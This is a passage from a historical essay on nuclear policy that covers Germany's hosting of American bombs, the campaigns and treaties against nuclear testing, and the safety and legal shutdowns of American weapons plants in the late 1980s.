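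In 2009 a new German government tried to have the American nuclear bombs removed from the country. The Free Democrats, led by Guido Westerwelle, had campaigned for removal. They returned to office in coalition with Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, and Westerwelle became foreign minister. The coalition agreement promised to press the United States and NATO to withdraw the bombs. The timing looked good because Barack Obama had just called for a world without nuclear weapons. In March 2010 the Bundestag backed the demand with votes from the government parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens. Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Norway joined Germany in asking NATO to discuss its nuclear policy.

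NATO decides by consensus, however, and several eastern members saw the bombs as proof that the United States would defend them against Russia. Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, told the allies in April 2010 that they should not act unilaterally. That November, NATO declared that it would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons existed, and tied further cuts to reductions in Russia's larger stock of short-range weapons, in which Russia showed no interest. Merkel had never been enthusiastic about removing the bombs and did not want to quarrel with her allies. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the idea had little chance.

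Germany could probably have insisted that the United States remove its bombs, since they are there with German consent and the United States had withdrawn its bombs from Greece in 2001. The obstacle was mostly diplomatic, and the German government was not willing to accept the consequences of insisting.

Two cases from Rhineland-Palatinate show how much easier it was to challenge a reactor in court than nuclear weapons. In 1988 Germany's highest administrative court revoked a permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich power station because the authorities had not properly dealt with earthquake risk. The reactor had operated commercially for about a year, and it never ran again. About 40 kilometers away, a woman who lived near Büchel sued to have the bombs there removed. Courts rejected her case in 2011 and 2013, saying that the government has broad discretion in foreign and defense policy. The Constitutional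 Court turned down her complaint in 2018.

### New aircraft for the old mission

Germany had another chance to leave nuclear sharing because the Tornado jets assigned to carry the American bombs were wearing out. Without replacements that could carry the bombs, its air force would lose the mission even if Germany never asked for the bombs to be removed. In 2020 Rolf Mützenich, the Social Democrats' leader in the Bundestag, called for their removal.

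His party won the next election and formed a government with the Greens and the Free Democrats. Their 2021 coalition agreement set the goal of a Germany free of nuclear weapons, according to *Zu den in Deutschland stationierten amerikanischen Atomwaffen*, a note by the Bundestag's research service. The agreement also kept the country in nuclear sharing, as the government confirmed in a reply to the Bundestag (2022). The two commitments are compatible only if the American weapons can stay until there is a general disarmament agreement.

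In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's coalition chose the American F-35 to replace the Tornado. In April 2023 it closed the country's last reactors. The Greens, who grew out of the campaigns against both nuclear power stations and missiles, were in office for both decisions. They had wanted to close the reactors for four decades, and a 2011 law already required it. Leaving nuclear sharing would have meant a new dispute with the United States during a war in Europe.

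Germany is buying 35 F-35s for about €10 billion, primarily for nuclear sharing, according to *Germany receives F-35 fighter jet from USA* (2026). The manufacturer handed over the first one in Texas on September 18, 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany receives first F-35 fighter jet in US* (2026) reports that the first jets should reach Germany in late 2027 and that rebuilding Büchel for them will cost about €2 billion more.

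### What Germans told pollsters

If public opinion had decided these questions, Germany would probably have lost the bombs before it lost the power stations:

| Poll of Germans | Subject | Remove or close | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, forsa | US bombs | 85% | 10% |
| April 2019, YouGov | US bombs | 67% | 18% |
| June 2022, Infratest dimap | US bombs | 39% | 52% |
| April 2023, Infratest dimap | Last reactors | 34% | 59% |

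Groups that oppose nuclear weapons paid for the first two polls. The question in *Meinungen zu Atomwaffen* (2016), commissioned by the doctors' organization IPPNW, began by stating that the Bundestag had already called for removal, which must have raised the number who agreed. The poll for ICAN (2019), the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, used a more neutral question about whether the bombs should stay or go, so its lower figure is easier to believe. Telepolis (2022), a German online magazine, reports that 59 percent favored removal in a YouGov poll from the same year. Still, all three polls found clear majorities for removal.

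The invasion of Ukraine seems to have changed many minds. In June 2022, 52 percent of Germans polled wanted to keep the bombs, including 12 percent who wanted more or newer ones. Telepolis describes this as the first narrow majority for keeping them. Opinion also shifted in favor of reactors as energy prices rose. Most Germans had supported giving up nuclear power after Fukushima, but when the last reactors closed, 59 percent thought it was a mistake.

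Governments kept the bombs and closed the reactors when most people wanted the opposite. They were following commitments that earlier governments had made, to allies about the bombs and in domestic law about the reactors. The reactors' owners had also spent years preparing to close them and did not want to start again. Public opinion at the time can't explain why the two policies went in opposite directions, although the fear of reactors in 2011 helps explain why the law existed.

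Italians held similar views before the war in Ukraine. In a 2018 YouGov poll for ICAN, about two-thirds favored removing the bombs, but this had no visible effect on policy.

Germans are still uneasy about nuclear weapons. In October 2026, Walsroder Zeitung's *Angst vor Atomwaffenexplosion wächst* (2026) reported a survey by the federal radiation protection office in which more than two-thirds said they worried about nuclear weapons and nuclear accidents. People who fear a Russian bomb may still want an American one nearby.

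### A French addition

German leaders are now discussing how to supplement the American weapons. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered to extend France's nuclear protection to other European countries and said that France would enlarge its arsenal. France and Germany set up a joint group to work out the details. The Trump administration appeared to give tacit approval, according to *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (Höller, 2026). Nine countries had joined the French plan by July.

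That month, Nörvenich air base near Cologne temporarily hosted a French Rafale, a jet that can carry nuclear weapons. It was the first time Germany had hosted one. Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced there that German forces would take part, with conventional weapons, in a French nuclear exercise. According to South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026), he said earlier German leaders had refused French offers of nuclear cooperation, but that the world now required "new answers". He also promised that Germany would remain part of NATO's nuclear sharing and that the plan would complement it.

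France will keep sole control of its weapons and of any decision to use them, so German voters would have no more say over French bombs than they have over the American ones at Büchel. The offer also depends on French voters, who will elect Macron's successor in 2027.

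## Nuclear testing: the atmospheric ban of 1963 and the halt of 1992

Campaigners had more success against nuclear tests than against the weapons themselves. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and the United States has not tested anywhere since September 1992. Unlike missiles in silos, bomb tests put radioactive material into the food of the people they were supposed to protect. Testing was also easier to give up, because the weapons laboratories twice found another way to do much of the same work.

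### From the explosion to a child's teeth

Fission in a nuclear explosion produces many kinds of lighter atoms, including strontium-90 in a few of every hundred fissions. The fireball vaporizes this debris, which condenses into particles or sticks to dust. Coarse grains fall nearby within hours, while finer ones can drift for weeks until rain washes them down. The cloud from a hydrogen bomb rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, where debris can stay for a year or more and spread over much of a hemisphere.

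Cows then eat the strontium-90 with their grass. An animal's body treats strontium much like calcium, so some of it passes into milk and then into the growing bones and teeth of children, where it irradiates the bone and marrow and raises the risk of bone cancer and leukemia. Scientists called this route the "milk pathway", according to Medical Xpress (2009). Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so more than a fifth of what fell in 1963 still exists.

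Fallout became a public issue after March 1, 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, exploded with two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat more than 80 miles away. One crew member died that September.

The Atomic Energy Commission told worried parents that fallout added little to the radiation everyone receives from rocks and space. Critics such as the chemist Linus Pauling replied that even a tiny risk could harm many people if everyone in the world faced it. These claims could both be true. If fallout made one person in a million ill, most towns would have no cases, but there would be 3,000 among the three billion people then alive.

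### The baby-tooth survey

In 1958 scientists and other residents of St. Louis founded the Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, and late that year they began to collect baby teeth. A baby tooth takes up most of its strontium before birth and in the first year or so of life, so a tooth that falls out at age seven shows roughly how much strontium-90 was in the food of the mother and baby seven years earlier. Bones contain similar evidence, but researchers could get them only from autopsies. The booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* called the teeth that children were then losing "an irreplaceable source of scientific information".

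Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey. Her volunteers held "Tooth Roundups" in schools and cataloged tens of thousands of teeth a year, according to Missouri Encyclopedia. Parents filled in a card with details such as the child's date of birth and where the mother had lived during pregnancy. A single tooth held too little strontium-90 to measure, so the laboratory at Washington University sorted the teeth into groups, crushed them and tested them in batches. It shielded its radiation counter with steel from a First World War battleship, presumably because steel made before 1945 contains no fallout. The federal government, which was also conducting nuclear tests, paid for much of the work through the Public Health Service.

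Families eventually sent in about 320,000 teeth. The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s. The survey's best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much in their teeth as those born in 1950, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. (Medical Xpress gives the later birth year as 1964.)

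That figure can't have influenced the 1963 treaty, because a child born in 1963 would not lose a first tooth until about 1969. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University and Louise's husband, presented the survey's results to the Senate in 1963 in support of the treaty, but he could only have had data on children born before about 1958. A fiftyfold increase also shows little about danger by itself, since the level in 1950 was close to zero. The survey measured exposure and did not try to count illnesses.

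Iodine-131 may have harmed Americans more than strontium-90 did. It also reached children through milk, and it collected in the thyroid gland. Later federal estimates put the extra thyroid cancers from the Nevada tests in the tens of thousands. But iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so nobody could detect it in teeth years later.

### How testing became a question of family health

In the 1950s the government defended testing on strategic grounds, and it could always say that it had secret information its critics lacked. Fallout gave people a reason to object that did not require any opinion about Soviet missiles. SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which *Saturday Review* editor Norman Cousins helped found in 1957, used this objection effectively. It wanted disarmament in the long run but concentrated on testing, and by the summer of 1958 it had about 130 chapters.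 Its most famous advertisement, which ran in April 1962 under the headline "Dr. Spock is worried," showed Benjamin Spock, whose book on baby care was in millions of American homes, looking down at a little girl.

Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day protest on November 1, 1961, two months after the Soviet Union broke a three-year pause in testing. Dagmar Wilson, who illustrated children's books, and a few friends in Washington asked women to leave their homes and jobs for the day. By the organizers' count, 50,000 took part in 60 cities. One of their slogans was "Pure Milk, Not Poison". They presented themselves as ordinary mothers, which made them hard to attack as Communists. When a House committee tried in December 1962, supporters brought babies and flowers to the hearing, and newspapers made fun of the congressmen.

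Despite concern about fallout, most Americans did not want their country to stop testing unilaterally. In the summer of 1961, Gallup found that people favored resuming American tests by about two to one. President Kennedy resumed underground tests that September and atmospheric tests the following April.

### Cousins, Khrushchev and the treaty of 1963

The Americans, British and Soviets had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on how to enforce it underground. Aircraft could collect debris from an atmospheric test far outside the country that conducted it, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The American government therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and Soviet leaders suspected the inspectors would be spies.

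The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments and made them more willing to compromise. That December Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to allow two or three inspections a year. He thought an American negotiator had indicated this would be enough, but Kennedy's officials asked for at least eight, and later seven.

Cousins visited Khrushchev that same month, mainly on behalf of Pope John XXIII, who wanted better treatment for Christians in the Soviet Union. Kennedy asked Cousins to tell Khrushchev that the United States sincerely wanted better relations. In April 1963 Cousins met Khrushchev again, at his Black Sea retreat. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept three inspections and that the new American demand had made him look foolish. Cousins told him it had been an honest misunderstanding. He then reported to Kennedy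 that Khrushchev was under pressure from hard-liners and from China, and urged Kennedy to make a dramatic offer of peace.

In a speech at American University in Washington on June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Three weeks later Khrushchev proposed to leave underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections. The negotiators finished in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

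The Senate still had to approve the treaty, and early mail to Congress was heavily against it. Cousins helped organize a national campaign of advertisements and speakers, and by September polls showed about 80 percent of Americans in favor. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling the main credit for moving the president toward the treaty. His testimony deserves weight because he was in the White House and had no obvious reason to flatter outsiders. But SANE had been campaigning for almost six years, and the agreement came nine months after the missile crisis, so the crisis probably explains the timing better. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would make it harder for China to get the bomb, and Khrushchev, who had fallen out with the Chinese, had less reason to protect their interests. Fallout also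 helps explain why both leaders could accept a partial ban as a real achievement, because the ban ended the tests the public feared most while still allowing underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

### The explosions move underground

The treaty limited where the three countries could test but not how often. The official American total is 1,054 tests, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Gallery of U.S. Nuclear Tests*. Most of them came after the treaty:

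| Period | Above ground or under water | Underground | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 to August 1963 | 215 | about 115 | 18 |
| August 1963 to September 1992 | 0 | about 725 | 25 |

The move to underground testing is an unusually clear case of displacement, in which opposition changed the program without ending it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on three conditions, which Kennedy accepted: the government would keep up an ambitious program of underground tests, fund the laboratories well and stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere.

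The treaty was still a large gain for public health. Strontium-90 in children's food declined once the debris from the 1961 and 1962 tests had come down, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Underground tests occasionally leaked. In December 1970 one in Nevada, called Baneberry, vented a radioactive cloud thousands of feet into the air. But families no longer had much reason to worry about fallout in milk, and SANE and Women Strike for Peace lost their most persuasive argument. Both soon turned their attention to the war in Vietnam.

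People who lived near a test site still had reasons to object. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned a five-megaton explosion under Amchitka, an Alaskan island in an earthquake zone. Activists in Vancouver sailed toward it in a fishing boat, a voyage that led to the founding of Greenpeace. Other opponents sued under the environmental law that plaintiffs had just used to defeat the agency in the Calvert Cliffs case. An appeals court thought they had raised serious questions about the agency's environmental review but would not stop the test, because the government said national security required it. The Supreme Court also refused, by 4 to 3, and the bomb went off a few hours later. The agency never tested at Amchitka again but continued testing in Nevada.

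### From Semipalatinsk to the vote in Congress

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined. His officials said that the pause was propaganda, that cheating would be hard to detect and that American warheads needed testing. American and Soviet scientists responded to the concern about cheating in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. That August the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint, but it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

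Public pressure played a larger part in the next Soviet halt. The main test site was near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where the military had set off more than 450 nuclear explosions since 1949, over a hundred of them above ground. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from two underground tests. That month the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet parliament, used a scheduled television appearance to denounce the tests and invite viewers to a meeting in Alma-Ata, the Kazakh capital. About 5,000 people came. They named their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with Americans protesting at the Nevada test site, and collected more than a million signatures.

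The Soviet government cancelled 11 of the 18 tests it had planned for 1989 and held its last test at Semipalatinsk that October. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991, days after a failed coup in Moscow. Most opponents of military programs had failed, but the Kazakhs succeeded, largely because the Soviet state was losing control of its republics. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990 at the military's other test site, in the Russian Arctic.

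Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and France paused its tests the following April. In the United States, supporters of a halt could now argue that there was no arms race to win. The freeze campaign had demanded an end to testing a decade earlier, and thousands of protesters had been arrested in Nevada, but most of the votes in Congress came after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Congress passed a nine-month moratorium. After the moratorium, the law allowed at most 15 tests, mainly to make warheads safer, and none after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked these terms but signed them that October because they were part of a spending bill that also paid for a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas.

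Bill Clinton carried out none of the 15 tests. He kept extending the moratorium and in September 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Approval required two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in October 1999. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that the ban would hinder modernizing the arsenal (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The treaty has 188 signatures but cannot take effect until 44 listed countries have ratified it. Eight of them never have, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Nearly every country has observed the ban anyway, and only North Korea has tested in this century, most recently in 2017.

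### Weapons work without explosions

The laboratories had used tests to try out new designs and to check their understanding of old ones. After 1992 they had to judge without test explosions whether aging warheads would still work. The program for doing this is called stockpile stewardship.

Engineers take some warheads apart each year and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. Physicists enter the findings into computer models of an explosion and check the models against records from the old tests. The Livermore laboratory runs many of these models on El Capitan, a supercomputer that cost about $600 million. Other machines supply measurements that the old tests did not. Scientists at Los Alamos take X-ray images of imploding mock warheads that contain a substitute for the plutonium. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which cost about $3.5 billion, fires 192 laser beams at a tiny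 capsule to reproduce some of the conditions inside a hydrogen bomb.

The closest thing to a nuclear test is a subcritical experiment in a tunnel under the Nevada desert. Chemical explosives compress real plutonium, but too little of it to sustain a chain reaction (in the notation used earlier, *k* stays below 1).

Clinton promised to fund this work when he committed himself to a complete test ban, much as Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs more underground tests. The work has been expensive, though its cost is hard to separate from the rest of the weapons budget. The U.S. Department of Energy requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities in fiscal 2027, 35 percent more than the year before, but that total also covers rebuilding warheads and the factories that make them, so it far exceeds the cost of doing without tests.

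Since the 1990s the laboratory directors have reported every year on the condition of the stockpile, and none of their reports has led to a test. The halt seems to have limited the designers, who have mostly rebuilt existing warheads. Few of them would trust a radically new design that was untested. But the United States gave up less than its rivals, because it had more data. Russia had conducted 715 tests and China only 45, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, so new tests would probably teach Chinese designers the most. The experts Losey interviewed in *Experts* (2025) also warned that an American return to testing would give other countries a chance to catch up.

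### Trump's order and what followed

On October 29, 2025, Trump wrote that, because of other countries' programs, he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". It was unclear what he meant. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, would carry out any nuclear test, and *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the department already routinely tests weapons without nuclear explosions. When reporters asked Trump two days later whether he wanted explosions, he answered, "I am not going to say", according to AFP's *Trump stirs global tensions, confusion with nuclear test order* (2025).

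Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said on November 2 that the tests would be "noncritical explosions" (Madhani 2025, *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts*). CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* takes this to mean subcritical experiments. But in a television interview taped earlier and broadcast the same day, Trump claimed that Russia and China were testing secretly and said that the United States would test too. At the United Nations, the United States had for the first time cast the only vote against an annual resolution supporting the test ban.

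The administration made its accusation more specific in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 treaty. American officials think China used decoupling, exploding a device inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock and distant seismographs.

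Another American official called the 2020 event a "probable explosion" on the basis of seismic signals, according to Newsday. China denied it and said that Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. The Arms Control Association, which strongly supports the ban, considers the data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations inconclusive. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a full-scale test is extremely unlikely, even with decoupling, because the monitoring is sensitive. A very small test is harder to rule out. If the treaty were in force, its members could request an inspection, so the Senate's refusal to ratify it in 1999 has made the American accusation harder to prove.

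By the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, the United States had still not conducted a nuclear explosion. The budget request for fiscal 2027 had no line for one, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that preparing even a contained underground test would take at least 36 months. On September 30 the government set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, which NNSA (2026) said was meant to help it learn to detect decoupled tests like the alleged Chinese one. RT's *Захарова* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium but said Russia was still observing it.

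Nevada would be the most likely site for a new test. In May 2025 its legislature unanimously asked for the moratorium to continue, the Arms Control Association reports. Like the freeze referendums, the resolution does not bind the federal government. Unless a new underground test leaked radioactive material, its opponents would also have a weaker health argument than the mothers who protested in 1961.

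In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that came from China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying Western reports in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), said the American side was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. Such visits could help settle what happened at Lop Nur.

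## American weapons factories: closed on safety and environmental grounds

Between early 1987 and late 1989, the United States stopped making plutonium for weapons, tritium, and the plutonium cores that set off its warheads. The shutdowns followed mistakes by reactor operators, reviews that found old and neglected equipment, and an FBI search for evidence of crimes at a factory near Denver. No treaty or presidential plan called for them. They are the strongest evidence against the idea that nobody could restrict a military nuclear program, although the end of the Cold War makes them harder to interpret.

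The weapons complex had 14 facilities in 13 states and more than 100,000 workers, according to *Complex Cleanup* (1991), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. Reactors at Hanford and at Savannah River, in South Carolina, made plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes a warhead's explosion more powerful. Rocky Flats, in Colorado, shaped the plutonium into warhead cores called pits. It was the only factory that made pits in quantity, so closing it would stop the production of new warheads.

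### Plants that inspected themselves

The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, both ran and regulated these plants. Officials thought the work was too urgent for outside regulation, according to Resources' *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex*. The department was exempt from federal workplace safety rules. When people near Rocky Flats asked about hazards there, officials often told them the records were secret. The Office of Technology Assessment found contaminated groundwater at almost every site and partly blamed "decades of self-regulation".

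Secrecy also protected military sites in court. The Navy had built 48 earth-covered magazines at West Loch, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. It admitted that they could hold nuclear weapons but would not say whether they did. A short assessment had found no significant effect on the environment, so the Navy never wrote a full impact statement, which every new power station needed after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Local peace activists sued in March 1978, complaining that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities.

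As a compromise, an appeals court told the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" statement on the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch, without admitting that any were there. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this solution in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist's opinion separated two duties in the National Environmental Policy Act. An agency must consider environmental harm when it makes a decision, and it must tell the public what it found. But Congress had made the second duty subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified military secrets, including the location of nuclear weapons. Rehnquist reasoned that because the Navy could have withheld a real statement, a court could not order it to write a hypothetical one.

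If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it still had to study the environmental effects, even if only its own officials could read the study. This duty arose from a proposal to store the weapons, not from building a magazine that could hold them, and whether the Navy had made such a proposal was secret. Rehnquist concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny", so no outsider could enforce the duty. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Brennan, agreed with the result but stressed that the military must release any part of such a study that isn't secret.

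The ruling protected secrets but did not exempt every military project from environmental law. *The Application of NEPA to Nuclear Weapons Production, Storage, and Testing* (Sauber, 1984) describes earlier cases with different outcomes. One court had held that the Navy must follow the act when it built a base for Trident submarines, and another had stopped military tests on the Pacific atoll of Enewetak. A third had refused to review nuclear tests in Nevada because they involved national security. Factories were more exposed to environmental law than weapons depots because their locations were publicly known and their waste ran into public rivers.

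### Mercury at Oak Ridge

In May 1983 the Department of Energy disclosed that Y-12, its weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had lost about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. The plant had used the mercury to process lithium for hydrogen bombs. That September the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued.

Their case depended on the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which sets rules for storing, treating and disposing of hazardous waste. The department argued that the act did not apply to weapons plants because the Atomic Energy Act covered their activities, and that complying would force it to reveal secrets. In April 1984 a federal judge disagreed, holding that the waste law applied to a weapons plant wherever it was consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary,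 *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984). He also found that Y-12 was discharging pollutants without the permits that federal water law required.

The department could still object to a particular rule, but it could no longer keep inspectors out of a whole plant because of what the plant made. An inspector could check a waste pond without learning how a warhead works, so the secrecy argument was weaker than it had been in Hawaii. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and later many states, gained authority over hazardous waste at weapons plants. In 1987 the department accepted that this authority covered chemical waste mixed with radioactive material, but it continued to regulate nuclear safety itself.

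Environmental law could also change a weapons project without stopping it. In 1983 opponents won a ruling that the Department of Energy had to write an environmental impact statement before restarting the L reactor at Savannah River. The department wrote one, promised a 1,000-acre lake to cool the reactor's hot water, and announced in *L Reactor Operation* (1984) that it would go ahead with the restart. The reactor was making plutonium again by the end of 1985.

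### Hanford after Chernobyl

The government announced in 1971 that it would shut down Hanford's N Reactor, then gave in to lobbying from nearby towns and the region's members of Congress, according to The Spokesman-Review. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 made the N Reactor much harder to defend. Like the Chernobyl reactor, it used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat, and lacked the thick containment dome of most American power stations.

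The government ordered six studies of the N Reactor. In one, six consultants made 88 recommendations. Two of the consultants wanted to close the reactor immediately and permanently, unless the country needed its plutonium for national security. The other four would have let it run for five more years after repairs. Joseph Salgado, the department's under secretary, chose a six-month shutdown for improvements. He said there was no spare capacity to allow a permanent one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Shut Down, Modify Chernobyl-Like Reactor*.

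The reactor stopped in January 1987 and never restarted. A year later the repairs had cost $70 million and were within two months of completion, but the department wanted to mothball the reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *$70-Million Overhaul of Nuclear Reactor Nearly Done* reported that mothballing it would save $150 million in operating costs in the next year's budget. Officials said the country had substantial reserves of plutonium and could recover more from the warheads of missiles it was giving up under the INF Treaty. The reactor was also wearing out, because radiation had made its graphite swell, and by the mid-1990s the core would have pressed against the top of its enclosure.

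Opponents had less influence on this decision than Chernobyl did. They had sued over the panel's closed meetings and lost. Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon, who had sponsored the freeze resolution, campaigned to close the reactor, and the company that ran it accused him of wanting to end all weapons production. But the plutonium surplus seems to have been the deciding factor, and it existed almost four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

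### A bad startup at Savannah River

In August 1988, operators at Savannah River tried to start the P reactor and kept going even though it behaved in ways they could not explain. The Department of Energy shut it down on August 17. The K and L reactors were already idle for routine work, and the department decided to keep them off until it had improved equipment and training at all three. This left the country with no source of new tritium.

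GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991) traced the incident to complacency, poor training and weak management by the Department of Energy. GAO had told Congress in 1988 that the weapons plants needed an independent overseer, and Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that year. The board can inspect plants and make recommendations, but it cannot license plants or impose fines.

Reopening the reactors was slow. In September 1990, 84 percent of the K reactor's preventive maintenance was overdue. The month before, visiting officials had watched operators drain its radioactive coolant without checking the leak detector, which turned out to be broken. The Natural Resources Defense Council and a local group also sued to keep the reactor off until the department finished a cooling tower.

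The Energy Department cleared the K reactor to restart in December 1991, over the objections of environmentalists. Within days the reactor leaked water containing an estimated 6,000 curies of tritium into a nearby stream, according to Green Left's *Radioactivity leaks into US river*. It ran briefly in 1992. In March 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary put it on standby, after the department had spent about $1.5 billion on repairs and another $75 million on a cooling tower it never used. Lippman (1993) reported in *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut; 1,200 Layoffs Set* that the end of the Cold War had changed every assumption behind the restart.

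### The raid on Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats was 16 miles from downtown Denver, and by 1990 about 80,000 people lived within three miles of it. Drums of waste began leaking onto open ground in the 1950s. According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, officials did not admit this until 1970, when wind spread contaminated soil across the Denver area. Protesters sat on the plant's railroad tracks in 1978, and thousands tried to encircle it in 1983, but Rocky Flats kept making pits.

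On June 6, 1989, FBI agent Jon Lipsky got into the plant by arranging a briefing on ecoterrorism, and dozens of waiting FBI and EPA investigators followed him in. They took 135 boxes of records from the plant and another 49 from the department's offices in Albuquerque. The problems they were investigating included "pondcrete", a mixture of cement and waste sludge. The plant had left blocks of it outdoors for years, and rain had washed some of it into the soil.

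The department suspended plutonium work later that year and replaced Rockwell, the company that ran the plant. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) wanted to go much further and accused the department, Rockwell and its successor of "an on-going criminal enterprise", but prosecutors charged no individuals.

The raid would have been very unlikely before the Oak Ridge ruling. Storing waste without a permit could be a crime at Rocky Flats only because the waste law applied there. A private contractor was also easier to prosecute than the federal government, which is immune from fines unless Congress agrees to them.

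This immunity also limited states when they tried to enforce the law themselves. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations at Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati. Congress responded that October by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste law. The president can still exempt a site if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. The big plants had already stopped operating by then, but the act gave states more power over the cleanup.

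### Why the plants stopped and why they stayed closed

Hanford's reactor and the three at Savannah River were all idle more than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, so the end of the Cold War can't explain why the plants stopped. The government also intended to reopen most of what it had closed. As late as 1990, the Bush administration planned to restart all three Savannah River reactors and build two new ones, at a cost of more than $8 billion.

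The arms cuts of 1991 and 1992, rather than safety and environmental law, explain why the plants stayed closed. The K reactor had passed its reviews and run again, so it would probably have kept making tritium if the arsenal had still needed it. Rocky Flats was preparing to resume work in January 1992 when President Bush cancelled further production of the W88, a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. That left the plant with nothing to make. Even if every plant had been clean and well run, the cuts would have idled most of them within a few years.

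Production therefore stopped when it did because of the law and accidents, and the end of the Cold War kept it from resuming soon. Closing the factory probably did more to limit new warheads than the whole freeze campaign. Because production stopped earlier than it otherwise would have, the Navy received only about 400 W88s, far fewer than it had planned, and used an older warhead on its other missiles.

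Local protest is harder to credit with the closures. Demonstrations drew attention to Rocky Flats for a decade without stopping it, while lawyers using a pollution statute got results at Oak Ridge in seven months. Many neighbors wanted the plants open. Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina opposed mothballing the K reactor, which employed thousands of his constituents. SRS Watch's *Major Savannah River Site (SRS) Public Interest Victories* (2024), a local campaign group's list, includes the K and L reactors but says only that activists "opposed" them, which seems an accurate description of their role.

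The arsenal survived because it could live off what the factories had already made. Pits last for decades. Tritium decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so after *n* years the fraction left is

0.945ⁿ

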